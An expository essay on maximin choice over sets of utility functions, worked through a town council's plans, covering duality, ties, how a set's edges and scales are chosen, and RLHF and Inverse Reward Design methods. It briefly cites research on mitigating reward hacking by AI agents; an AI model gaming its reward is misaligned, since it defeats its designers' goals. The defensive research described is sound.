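Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual finds nonnegative weights that sum to 1, one for each extreme function, to minimize the score of the best plan under the weighted mixture. In other words, it minimizes V, so linear programming duality proves the minimax theorem for polygons. Mixing the extreme functions in proportion to these dual weights produces a least favorable function.

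With a = b = 1, the dual weights are 4/7 on t = −1 and 3/7 on t = 1, so the weighted average of t is −1/7. The weights resemble the lottery's probabilities only by coincidence. If b = 2, the weights become 5/7 and 2/7, while the lottery stays the same.

An extreme function's dual weight measures its influence on the guaranteed score. If a small revision to the function changes its score for the chosen option, the guaranteed score changes by approximately that change times the dual weight. Suppose the people who hold the view at t = −1 turn out to care slightly less about income, with a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. Their score for the lottery falls by 0.94, so the guaranteed score should fall by about 4/7 of this, or 0.54. Solving the revised problem gives a fall of 0.535. The same revision at t = 1, where the dual weight is 3/7, lowers the guaranteed score by about 0.41.

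In the first case the council also changes its lottery, reducing the probability of A from 0.43 to 0.36. The approximation can ignore this adjustment because small moves away from the best lottery, with the dual weights held fixed, have almost no effect on its score. John Danskin gave the general version of this envelope argument for problems of this type in a 1967 monograph. The argument requires care when there are ties, as there is between A and B at a = 2/3 without D. If a decreases from there, the guaranteed score rises by 4 points per unit (A's exposure to visitors), but if a increases, the score falls by only 1 point per unit (B's exposure).

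The same calculation shows why the edges are irrelevant once the council hedges. Moving the lower edge changes the chosen option's score there by the distance moved times the option's extra visitors. The lottery between A and D has no extra visitors on average, so its score does not change, even though the edge has a dual weight of 4/7. Revising the weight on income still matters, because it moves the utility function off the line along which the council has hedged.

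A function that does not bind has a dual weight of zero, and small revisions to it have no effect. With only A, B and C available and a = b = 1, the council chooses B, which scores 7 at t = −1 and 9 at t = 1. The hotel owners at t = 1 could lower their score for B by up to two points without affecting the choice or the guarantee.

If the set of utility functions is compact and convex and has dimension d, at most d + 1 of its extreme functions are enough to fix the guaranteed score. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, by which every member of such a set, including a least favorable function, is a mixture of at most d + 1 extreme points. In the box with 20 doubtful weights, at most 21 of the million corners are needed. If the council deleted all the others, its original choice would still be a maximin option, although other options might now tie with it. Similarly, some maximin lottery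 mixes at most d + 1 plans. With one doubtful weight, the town never needs a lottery over more than two plans.

### Ties and dominated choices

Maximin ranks options only by their worst score, so it can leave the council indifferent between options that are far from equally good. At a = 2/3, without D, plans A and B both have a robust value of 22/3, or about 7.33. Maximin therefore permits B, even though A scores higher at every other weight in the interval and leads by 12 to 8.5 at t = 0.5. B is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another option scores at least as well under every function in the value set and better under at least one.

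This tie occurs at one exact value of a, but ties can also persist. Suppose the council is sure that visitors do no harm but thinks they may be worth nothing, so t runs from 0 to 1. Plans with features (10, 4) and (10, 0) then both have a robust value of 10, so maximin does not distinguish between them.

Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, showed that the standard approach to robust linear problems can produce dominated solutions. They developed methods to check whether a solution is dominated and to find one that isn't, by solving problems no more complex than the original. In their numerical experiments on investment portfolios, inventory and project management, the undominated solutions could perform significantly better than the usual ones.

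Ties like these are common in practice, according to Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*. One of their examples is a simplified radiation treatment in which the uncertainty is about the patient. Two parts of a tumor each need a dose between 50 and 60, and the doctor learns the exact requirements only after the first of two sessions. Each session must deliver between 20 and 40 to both parts, and harm to healthy tissue is proportional to the total dose. In the worst case the total has to be 60, and every permitted first dose allows that. But a first dose of 35 never does better than one of 25, and if both parts turn out to need only 50, it forces a total of at least 55, while 25 allows a total of 50.

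A simple way to avoid dominated choices is to break ties with a function from the interior of the value set, such as t = 0.5. If one option dominates another, its lead is linear across the set, never negative and somewhere positive. By the argument used for the boundary-or-hedge result, a lead of zero at any interior function would mean a lead of zero everywhere. The dominating option is therefore strictly ahead at every interior function, so the tied option with the highest score at the chosen function is undominated. A function at an edge may not work, since at a = 2/3 the plans A and B tie exactly at t = −a. *Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization* extends the theory to convex sets that are not polygons, where interior points are also important.

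The central estimate has no effect on the maximin choice while the ends of the interval stay fixed, but it can decide between tied options. Different interior functions may pick different undominated options, so the council still has to decide which function it trusts. It doesn't need this tie-break when a least favorable function lies in the interior of the value set, because every maximin option is then a complete hedge with the same score, and none can dominate another.

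## Where the edges of a value set come from

Without a hedge, the council's choice among plans A, B and C depends on −a, the lowest weight on extra visitors in its value set. Somebody has to decide to include this weight and exclude anything lower. A function's grounding is the evidence or judgement that supports its place in the set. If the functions at the edge always have the weakest grounding, the maximin rule gives the most influence to the functions that should have the least. Whether the edge functions do have the weakest grounding depends on how people build the set.

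### Sets built from a person's answers

Preference robust optimization is a branch of operations research for decision makers whose utility functions are only partly known. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, consider every utility function consistent with what is known about the decision maker, such as risk aversion or a preference for particular lotteries over others. The decision maker then applies the maximin rule to that set.

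Suppose a council member prefers plan A to a plan with 8 of income and no extra visitors. Then 10 + 4t is at least 8, so her t is at least −0.5. If she also prefers a plan with 16 of income and no extra visitors to plan A, her t is at most 1.5. Every comparison adds an inequality like these. As *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) explains, the set stays convex and shrinks as she answers more questions.

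The edge is the weight at which she would find the two options in the question equally good, so it depends on which question the council asked. If the council had compared A with a plan that brings 7 of income instead of 8, she would have given the same answer, and the council would have learned only that t is at least −0.75. Among A, B and C, the maximin choice is A when the lower end is −0.5 and B when it is −0.75.

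A reliable answer rules out the weights beyond the edge, but it gives little support to the weights just inside. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such comparisons, a person prefers one option to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first option's lead in score. If t = 0.5, Plan A leads the plan with 8 of income by 4 points, so a person with that weight would prefer A 98 percent of the time. At t = −0.5 the probability is 50 percent, and at t = −0.6 it is 40 percent. The answer is therefore only slight evidence for −0.5 over −0.6, but the set includes −0.5 and excludes −0.6.

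Researchers can also start from a single plausible utility function and include every function near it. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) describes this and pairwise comparison as the two widely used approaches. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) measures nearness by the Kantorovich distance, which was designed for probability distributions and reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The distance also works for utility functions that rise from 0 to 1, because they have the same shape as cumulative probability curves. A radius then sets the edge, like the r in the council's "0.5 plus or minus r", and the central function does not determine how large that radius should be.

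### Samples and confidence levels

Another approach begins with a probability distribution over utility functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this for a simulated robot that crosses a map. A designer writes a reward function, the robot's counterpart of a utility function, for the terrain she expects. The method assumes that her function probably works well on that terrain and uses it as evidence of what she wants. It calculates how likely each possible set of reward weights is, draws a sample of them, and applies the maximin rule to the sample to choose a route.

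The worst member of a sample tends to get worse as the sample grows. Suppose the council's beliefs about t follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The table shows the lower end of the set under several rules. For rules that use samples, it gives the average lowest draw.

| Rule | Lower end of t | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 10 samples | −0.27 | A |
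| Lowest of 100 samples | −0.75 | B |
| Lowest of 1,000 samples | −1.12 | B |
| Middle 95 percent of the distribution | −0.48 | A |
| Middle 99 percent of the distribution | −0.79 | B |

The council's beliefs are the same in every row. Drawing more samples usually makes an estimate more accurate, but here it moves the edge outward without limit. With intervals, the choice switches from A to B at about the 98 percent level, so the usual levels of 95 and 99 percent lead to different choices, even though both are conventions unrelated to visitors.

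The distribution also gives the edge little support. Its density at −0.79 is about 1/28 of its density at 0.5 and almost the same as at −0.80, which the 99 percent interval excludes.

The edge moves further out when many weights are uncertain. If the council has independent normal estimates of 20 weights, an ellipsoid that contains all 20 true weights with 95 percent probability extends 5.6 standard deviations in each direction, because it must cover errors in many weights at once. A plan that affects only visitors would then have its worst score at t = −2.3 instead of −0.48, even though the council is as sure about visitors as before.

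A small sample may instead miss the bad combinations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two versions of their method, one that finds the worst sampled function for the route as a whole and one that finds the worst function separately at each step. The second was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because it only needs the worst case for each type of terrain to appear in at least one sampled function, while the first needs a single function that captures the worst case for every type at once.

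Developers of language models face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Since a single reward model can be wrong, some researchers train several and use the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that this is one end of a continuous scale. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability toward low scores but pays a cost for doing so, and a parameter β sets the cost. The resulting reward is

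−β · log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average is over the scores r from the different reward models. When β is very large this is the ordinary average, and as β approaches zero it becomes the minimum.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it −1. The average is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. The formula gives 0.18 for β = 1 and −0.84 for β = 0.1. The ten scores do not determine β. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient that keeps the language model close to its starting point, a choice they say they made for simplicity.

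They also examine a common shortcut, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. For β = 0.1 in this example, it gives about −3, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores. They point out that no distribution over those scores could justify such a value. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five, the relative error is about 71 percent.

### Where no data constrain the set

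Evidence tends to be thin at the edge partly because most data come from ordinary options. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* makes a related point about calibrated learning, which corrects estimates that have been systematically too high or too low. This can fix frequent errors, but "extreme values that you've rarely encountered would remain a concern". Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal the essay criticizes, replied that the set of possible utility functions must be massive enough to make one confident that nothing is missing. Following that advice moves the edge outward, to functions with less and less support.

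In some directions, no evidence limits the set. The training map in Inverse Reward Design was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, with no lava. Every weight on lava leads to the same behavior on that map, so the designer's reward function gives no information about that weight. The prior distribution, which the researchers assumed before looking at her function, therefore determines how far the sampled lava weights extend.

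In the tests, 5 percent of the map was lava. The robot generally avoided it, even in a version where the designer had forgotten that lava might exist and the robot could not detect it directly. This was the right behavior only because lava is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same caution would make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold.

A correlation can also define the set. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, begin with a proxy reward and a reference policy, meaning a familiar way of behaving. Their set contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r in the situations that the reference policy encounters, with a fixed mean and variance. If the proxy has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and P is a new policy's average proxy reward, the new policy's worst-case reward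 is, apart from scale and zero point,

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

Here χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. The objective is again a central score minus a penalty. After dividing by r, the penalty's weight relative to the proxy reward is 0.48 at r = 0.9 and 1.73 at r = 0.5. Liu and colleagues describe r as a way to trade robustness against fidelity to the proxy. In their experiments, their method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one. However, calculating r directly would require the true reward, which the agent cannot observe.

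Liu and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't constrain rewards in situations the reference policy never visits, and that the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. Their guarantee therefore covers only policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits.

The town would have this problem if none of its past plans included illuminated signs. Any weight on signs, whether −0.5 or −1,000, would give those plans the same scores and the same correlation with the council's proxy. Plan A would then have no lowest score, as when t had no lower limit, and the council would have to reject it unless someone set a limit on the weight. If the lowest weight on visitors is −0.5, the council chooses A when the limit for signs is −0.1 and B when it is −0.2, and the past plans provide no evidence about which limit is right.

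### When the extremes have the most support

The sets so far were built outward from an estimate or from one person's answers, but a set can also start as a list of views that people hold. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) considers a population of several groups with different preferences. The method sorts the preference data into groups, learns a reward function for each, and trains a language model to maximize the lowest score that any of these functions gives it.

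Chakraborty and colleagues give an example that uses IMDB movie reviews. The majority wants positive reviews and doesn't care much about length, while the minority wants short reviews and doesn't care about tone. The usual method pools all the comparisons and fits a single reward function. They show that the best fit reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares of the data. In this example, neither group has those average preferences. When they trained a language model on the pooled data, it wrote very positive text but didn't keep it short. They also derive a minimum distance between the pooled reward function and each group's own, which grows as the group's share of the data falls.

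The hotel owners, at a weight of 1, and the people above the bars, at −1, are groups of this kind. The council can ask both for their reasons. A weight of 0.2 may have no supporters, and it is in the set only because the set is convex. The extreme points are the best-grounded members here. The weaker grounding of the mixtures between them does no harm to robust values, because the mixtures don't affect those values.

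When plan D is available, the least favorable weight is −1/7. This may also be a weight that nobody holds, but the lottery between A and D still guarantees both groups the same score.

A list of moral theories works the same way. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, has had serious defenders for more than two centuries, and so have theories that forbid some actions whatever their consequences. A theory that gives 37 percent weight to utilitarianism and 63 percent to one of these other theories may have no defenders.

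A value set supported by real people still needs a cut-off, because someone has to decide which groups to list and how finely to divide them. Suppose 20 people live above the bars and their average weight is −1, but one of them, whose bedroom faces the noisiest street, has a weight of −4. If the council uses group averages, a = 1 and it chooses B from A, B and C. If it counts every person separately, a = 4 and it chooses C. Dividing a group more finely can only widen the range or leave it the same, because the group's average lies between the averages of its parts. Groups that an algorithm has inferred from data have less support than groups whose members have spoken for themselves.

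The extreme functions tend to be the least grounded when the set surrounds an estimate, but usually not when it fills in the space between views that people hold.

### How economists set the size of the set

Economists have applied the maximin rule to sets of economic models instead of sets of utility functions. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) consider an agent who has one model and worries that it is slightly wrong. They advocate surrounding that model with alternatives that are hard to distinguish from it using the agent's data. The agent doesn't need to guard against an alternative that the data would easily have shown to be false.

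A detection error probability measures how hard it is to tell two models apart using data. Suppose one of two equally likely models produced the data, and a statistician picks the model that makes the data more probable. The detection error probability is the chance that she picks the wrong one. It is 0.5 if the data cannot distinguish the models and close to 0 if they are easy to tell apart. The economist chooses a probability to set how far the alternatives may be from the original model.

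The council could do the same with its weights. Suppose the estimate of 0.5 came from a survey with a standard error of 0.5. A statistician deciding between t = 0.5 and t = −0.5 would pick whichever is closer to the survey result. She would be wrong if the result fell on the wrong side of the midpoint, which is one standard error from each, so the detection error probability is 16 percent. If the council admits every weight whose detection error probability against the estimate is at least 20 percent, the lower end of the set is −0.34 and the council chooses A, whereas a threshold of 10 percent moves the lower end to −0.78 and the council chooses B.

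The method is better than drawing more samples in this respect, because the edge moves inward as the evidence improves. With four times as many survey responses, the standard error would be 0.25, and even the 10 percent threshold would put the lower end at −0.14, so the council would choose A with either threshold.

The probability can be hard to calculate exactly for the more complicated models economists use, so Anderson and colleagues derive an upper limit. When the difference between the models is constant over time, the limit is half of e^(−d²/8), where d is the separation in standard errors. For weights two standard errors apart, the limit is 30 percent and the exact probability is 16 percent.

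Other work uses the same idea. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (Hansen, Sargent and Wang) uses detection error probabilities to limit the single parameter that controls how much its agents care about robustness. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) presents them as a way to keep the amount of robustness empirically plausible. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* links the radius of the set to the two error rates of a future test, the chance of rejecting the baseline model when it is right and the chance of keeping it when it is wrong.

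The threshold is still a choice, though its meaning is much clearer than that of a radius. The method also can't limit the set in a direction where there are no data. If no past plan included illuminated signs, the detection error probability is 0.5 for every possible weight on them, so the set has no edge in that direction. The method is harder to apply to utility functions than to models of the economy. A model of the economy predicts data directly, but a utility function predicts what people choose only when combined with assumptions about how they make choices and mistakes, so the calibration is only as good as those assumptions.

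### Sims's objection

Christopher Sims, an economist at Princeton, criticized this line of research in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001). He regarded the minimax approach as a shortcut for constructing a set of prior beliefs, which decision makers should then compare with what they actually believe. He wrote that the results "may imply prior beliefs that obviously make no sense", in which case decision makers should discard the results.

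When a = 4 and only A, B and C are available, the council chooses C, as if it were certain that every thousand extra visitors cost the town the equivalent of 4 million in income. If nobody on the council finds that believable, by Sims's standard the council should reject the result. The objection is much weaker if a resident holds the weight of −4 and can explain it.

One possible reply is that the council doesn't need to believe in the worst case. Anderson and colleagues describe the worst-case model as a byproduct of solving the robust problem, and their agent still uses the original model as an approximation. Similarly, a council that chooses B when a = 1 can say it wants the guaranteed score of 7 and has no particular opinion about whether t is −1. The disagreement is about whether to judge a choice by the beliefs that would make it optimal.

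Sims thought that one should, because the maximin rule violates the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would prefer one option to another whether or not some event happens should also prefer it before finding out. He pointed out that applying the rule afresh to each new set of options can produce behavior that no single set of beliefs explains, and can even lead someone to accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose money. In the town with a = b = 1, adding plan D, a proposal to turn a hotel into offices, moves the least favorable weight from −1 to −1/7, even though the council learns nothing from the proposal about the value of visitors.

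Sims's main concern about the recent work on monetary policy was that researchers would consider only a narrow range of uncontroversial and technically convenient departures from their central model. He thought this was a more likely problem than absurd beliefs. The results would then stay close to those of the central model, and the language of robustness could distract people from the more important doubts.

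He gave two examples of such doubts. Economists did not know whether inflation has a long-run effect on output, or how likely a central bank was to lose control of falling prices. The three applied papers he discussed relied on local linear approximations, which ignore the zero floor on nominal interest rates. They allowed for uncertainty about their models' coefficients but made strong assumptions about these larger questions.

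The council could make the same mistake by spending months surveying residents to decide whether the lower end for visitors should be −0.5 or −0.75, while its value set fixes the weight on income at exactly 1 and leaves out each plan's effect on rents.

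## How scale and zero point decide which function binds

Fixing the weight on income at 1 leaves out other views about income, and it also puts all the council's utility functions on one scale, because an extra million adds one point to a plan's score whatever the weight on visitors. Counting extra visitors instead of total visitors gives the functions a common zero point, since a plan with no income and no extra visitors scores 0 under each. The maximin rule requires a common scale and zero point, but the preferences behind the functions don't determine them.

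For any positive number α and any number β, the function α·u + β represents the same preferences as u. But replacing u with α·u + β can change the maximin choice.

### Four versions of the same two views

Let a = b = 1, and suppose the council must choose A, B or C without randomizing. The people above the bars hold the view at t = −1, and the hotel owners hold the view at t = 1. Every row of the table describes the same two sets of preferences.

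| Version | Scores of A, B, C at t = −1 | Scores of A, B, C at t = 1 | Lowest scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 6, 7, 5 | 14, 9, 5 | 6, 7, 5 | B |
| 10 subtracted at t = 1 | 6, 7, 5 | 4, −1, −5 | 4, −1, −5 | A |
| Status quo C set to 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 9, 4, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | B |
| Each function runs from 0 to 1 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1, 4/9, 0 | 0.5, 4/9, 0 | A |

In the second row, every plan gets its lowest score from the hotel owners' function, so the council picks the plan the owners like best. Subtracting a large enough constant from any function in the set has the same effect, as long as the scores in the set are bounded. The rule then maximizes that function alone.

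The third row gives the same choice as the first because C already scored 5 under both functions, so setting it to zero takes 5 off every score. Applying the same α and β to all the functions never changes the maximin choice. In the fourth row, rescaling makes the hotel owners' 9-point gap between their best and worst plans the same size as the other group's 2-point gap. B's lowest score is now 4/9, just below A's 0.5.

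A shift can also remove the benefit of hedging. With plan D available, the lottery between A and D guaranteed 66/7. After the council subtracts 10 from the hotel owners' scores, no option scores more than 4 under their function, and A by itself guarantees 4.

The choice of zero point can even change which functions are extreme points. The function at t = 0 scores the plans 10, 8 and 5, halfway between the two groups' scores, so including it changes no robust value. Subtracting 3 from each of its scores leaves the preferences the same, but the scores become 7, 5 and 2, and the function is no longer a mixture of the other two. B's lowest score falls to 5, and the council chooses A.

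### A zero at some baseline

One way to fix the zero points is to pick a baseline and subtract its score under each function. Suppose the baseline brings m thousand extra visitors. With a = b = 1, a plan with income x₁ and extra visitors x₂ then has a robust value of

x₁ − |x₂ − m|,

apart from a constant that is the same for every plan. The council is penalizing distance from the baseline. At m = 0, the status quo, B is ahead by 7 to 6, and A takes the lead once m exceeds 1.5.

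Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this problem with their robot. Adding a constant to every route's features changes nothing when the robot maximizes its average reward over a set of reward functions, but it can change the robot's choice when it maximizes the worst case. In their example, the designer measures the features of two actions so that the second action's are all zero. The robot then takes the second action unless the first is better under every sampled function. They point out that the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary. The council would choose A if it measured visitor numbers relative to a tourism target of 5 thousand extra instead of today's number.

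The first of the three baselines tried is the robot's starting state. With this baseline, the robot tends to stay where it is when the sampled functions disagree strongly.

People who want an artificial agent to have little effect on the world can use a similar baseline, the outcome they expect if the agent shuts down. Every function scores that outcome as zero. Since the agent can always shut down, it never has to accept a negative robust value, and it acts only if no function in the set gives an expected loss. Multiplying a function by a positive number preserves this guarantee because it never turns a gain into a loss. If the set contains a function and its negative, the agent may have no reason to act.

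The guarantee depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a policy raises one function by 2 points and lowers another by 1 if the summer is dry, and does the reverse if it is wet. If the two kinds of summer are equally likely, the expected gain is half a point for both functions, so the agent adopts the policy. If it knew the summer would be dry, it would refuse. The baseline is also hard to predict, since it includes everything people would do without the agent.

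A more serious objection is that one function can crowd out the others. If a function's scores are far below the rest, the agent spends its effort raising it, as in the second row of the table. Setting each function to zero at the status quo removes the offset, but some functions are still harder to raise than others. Suppose the council has 10 million to divide between soundproofing, which raises the residents' function by 0.1 per million, and advertising, which raises the hotel owners' function by 1 per million. Maximin equalizes the two gains, so it puts about 9.1 million into soundproofing and guarantees each group about 0.9 points. Multiplying the residents' function by ten would make the money split evenly.

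A soft minimum, like the formula with β for combining reward models, would spread effort more evenly. Another option is to add up the functions when resources are small and approach maximin as resources grow. But both depend on the scale of each function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second baseline is the average features of the behavior that the designer's reward function produces on the training map. With this baseline, the robot defaults to doing what it would have done on that map. In the town example, the baseline would be the average of past plans, so the choice would be A if those plans brought more than 1,500 extra visitors on average, and B if they brought fewer.

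The third baseline subtracts the logarithm of the sum of e^(score) over all available routes. The result is the log of the probability that a noisy maximizer of that function would take the route. The council would subtract about 7.4 from the scores at t = −1 and 14.0 from those at t = 1, leaving A with a lowest score of −1.4 and B with −5.0. This baseline is close to each function's best available score, which the minimax regret rule subtracts.

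In an initial internal comparison, the training baseline worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, lists comparison with baseline features as an alternative to maximizing the worst case. But the two are hard to separate, because every worst-case calculation uses some baseline, even if nobody chose it.

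### Equal averages and equal spreads

A baseline fixes the zero points but leaves the scales open. Liu and colleagues fix both by requiring every reward function in their set to have the same mean M and standard deviation V under the reference policy. The worst-case reward of any policy is then M plus V times an expression that depends on neither. Changing M or V therefore doesn't change how the policies rank, so the paper sets M = 0 and V = 1.

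Suppose the town's reference policy picks A, B or C with equal chances. With M = 0 and V = 1, the scores of A, B and C are 0, 1.22 and −1.22 at t = −1, and 1.27, −0.09 and −1.18 at t = 1. The council chooses A because its lowest score, 0, is slightly higher than B's, −0.09. With M = 100 and V = 10, A's lowest score is 100 and B's is 99.1, so the council still chooses A. But if M were 1 for the hotel owners (t = 1) and 0 for the residents (t = −1), B's lowest score would be 0.91 and A's would still be 0, so B would win.

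The specific values of M and V are harmless, but the assumption that all the functions share them matters a great deal. A shared average makes the reference policy the baseline, because its average score is M under every function. A shared spread is a separate assumption, and some functions can't meet it. A function that depends only on illuminated signs has no spread if none of the reference plans has signs, and multiplying it by a constant can't give it any.

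Philosophers have defended equal spreads as fair. A common proposal for acting under moral uncertainty, when one is unsure which moral theory is right, is to choose the option with the highest average value across theories, weighting each theory by one's confidence in it. This requires putting the theories' values on a common scale. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) look for a scale that gives every theory "equal say".

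They reject the rule in the table's fourth row, which rescales each theory to run from 0 to 1. In their example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 percent confident in an absolute ban on lying. The worst outcome under the utilitarian theory is ten billion lives of agony. The 0-to-1 rule counts one lie as much as those ten billion lives, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family.

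Their alternative is to give every theory the same variance. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. With ordinary distance, this is the standard deviation. Other distance measures lead to other rules, including the 0-to-1 rule. They prefer variance partly because an argument based on voting power also supports it.

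MacAskill and colleagues see no need to equalize the theories' averages, since ranking options by expected value depends only on the differences between them. But the averages can change maximin's choice. If the council gives both functions a standard deviation of 1 and leaves their averages unchanged, A's lowest score is 6 and B's is 7.22, so it chooses B. If it also sets the averages to zero, it chooses A, as it does under Liu and colleagues' convention.

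Normalizing each function separately also bends the value set. When each function has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, plan C's lowest score across the interval is −1.41. It occurs at t = −2/3, where A and B tie, rather than at either end. The theorem about extreme points still holds for the normalized functions, but some that were in the middle of the interval are now extreme.

The variance also depends on which options the council counts. If it normalizes over A, B, C and D, the lowest scores become −0.56, −0.19, −1.6 and −0.71, so it chooses B instead of A, even though it doesn't want D. *Statistical normalization methods* recommends normalizing over all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely she originally thought each one was. This prevents cycles such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A, but she will often have little idea what the result of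 the normalization is. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which extends the method to agents that make many decisions in sequence, also reports a case in which an irrelevant option changes the choice.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) rejects scaling utility functions to a common variance as a basis for compromise because it can leave one party expecting to do worse than without the agreement.

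People can also exploit a normalization by misreporting their scores. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that, among methods that reach efficient outcomes by adding up normalized scores, only dictatorial ones are immune to lying. Choosing by the minimum score is also vulnerable to lying. Under the 0-to-1 rule, the people above the bars score A at 0.5, and the council chooses A. If they report 0.4 instead, the council chooses B, which they prefer.

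### Comparable levels

Economists have studied the same problem for people instead of utility functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a framework that Amartya Sen introduced in 1970 for specifying which comparisons between people's welfare are meaningful. A level comparison concerns whether one person is at least as well off under one option as another person is under a second option. A unit comparison concerns how large one person's gain is relative to another's. If neither is meaningful, no method of ranking options meets a short list of conditions, which include respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator. Maximin becomes possible if levels are comparable, and adding up welfare becomes possible if units are comparable.

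d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, showed how closely the choice of rule depends on this information. They compared utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, with leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. The same conditions characterize both, except for the one about comparability. Utilitarianism is unaffected if each person's zero point moves separately, while leximin is not.

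In the town, the sums for A, B and C are 20, 16 and 10. Subtracting 10 from the hotel owners' scores changes the sums to 10, 6 and 0. The order stays the same, although this subtraction changed the maximin choice from B to A. Multiplying the hotel owners' original scores by 0.1 instead gives sums of 7.4, 7.9 and 5.5, which puts B first.

When the council chooses among single options, maximin depends only on the levels of the scores, so the council could cube every score and still make the same choice. When it considers lotteries, the units also matter, because cubing every score changes how the average score of A and D compares with the score of B.

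Changing a function's scale can have opposite effects under summing and maximin. Suppose the status quo scores zero and we multiply the residents' scores by k, perhaps because the plans matter more to them than to the hotel owners. Summing selects A when k is small and B, the residents' favorite, when k is more than 5. Maximin selects B when k is small and A when k is more than 4, because scaling up the residents' gains makes their function less likely to be the lowest, which reduces their influence. Anyone who chooses a scale to give a group more say needs to know which rule the council will use.

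The town's original scale has some support. Two options fix both α and β if every function should give them the same scores. The status quo and a plan that brings 10 million in income and no extra visitors meet this condition, with scores of 5 and 10, if an extra 5 million is equally valuable under each view. That is plausible for a single person who is unsure how much she cares about visitors, but more doubtful for hotel owners and tenants, who may not benefit equally from the town's income.

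The scale and zero point of each function are therefore as much a part of the value set's specification as −a and b, and they need separate justification. Questions about preferences can't provide it, because a person whose function is u gives the same answers as one whose function is 10u − 50. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice, does infer units from how consistently people answer, but careless answers then make a group's preferences look weak, and the model doesn't determine the zero point. So a resident can show that she prefers B to A without giving the council any evidence about whether her function should bind.

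## What a set that is too wide or too narrow costs

Even with a common scale and zero point, the council can be wrong about which functions belong in its value set. Including a function that does not belong (a false inclusion) can make the council give up a good plan for a worse one. Omitting a function that does belong (a false exclusion) can leave the council with a plan worth far less than the plan's robust value.

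### The guarantee and its condition

Suppose one utility function, the true function, scores the options correctly. If it is in the value set, the chosen option is worth at least its robust value, because that is the lowest score any function in the set gives that option. This guarantee requires no probabilities, and it also holds if the true function is a mixture of functions in the set.

If the true function is neither a member of the set nor a mixture of members, the robust value is no longer a guaranteed minimum for the chosen option, though the option may still do well. For example, when the weight t on visitors runs from −0.5 to 1.5, the council chooses plan A, which has a robust value of 8. If the true weight is 10, A scores 50. A's score rises with t, so it falls below 8 only if the true weight is below −0.5.

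The guarantee covers only the chosen option, so another option may be much better under the true function. Adding functions to the set never makes the guarantee false, but it can weaken the guarantee and lead to a poor choice.

### Both errors in the town

The table shows one case of each error when the council chooses among A, B and C.

| Error | True t | Lower end of the set | Choice | Robust value | True score | Best true score |
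|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False inclusion | 0.5 | −4 | C | 5 | 5 | 12 (A) |
| False exclusion | −3 | −0.5 | A | 8 | −2 | 5 (B and C) |

In the first case, the weights near −4 should not be in the set, and including them makes the council keep the status quo and forgo 7 points. The loss rises in steps as the set widens. If the true weight is 0.5, the council loses nothing when the set's lower end is above −2/3. It loses 3.5 points when the lower end is between −2/3 and −3, because it picks B, and 7 points when the lower end is below −3. Moving the lower end from −4 to −400 does not increase the loss.

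A hedge reduces the loss from a wide set. With plan D available, the lottery between A and D scores 9.43 no matter how wide the set is, so the loss is 2.57 points instead of 7.

In the second case, the council expects at least 8 and gets −2. The shortfall of 10 is A's 4 thousand extra visitors multiplied by the 2.5 points between the true weight and the edge. If the council can carry out A at k times its size, with k times the income and visitors, the robust value becomes 8k and the true score −2k, so the shortfall grows to 10k. At k = 10, the council expects at least 80 and gets −20.

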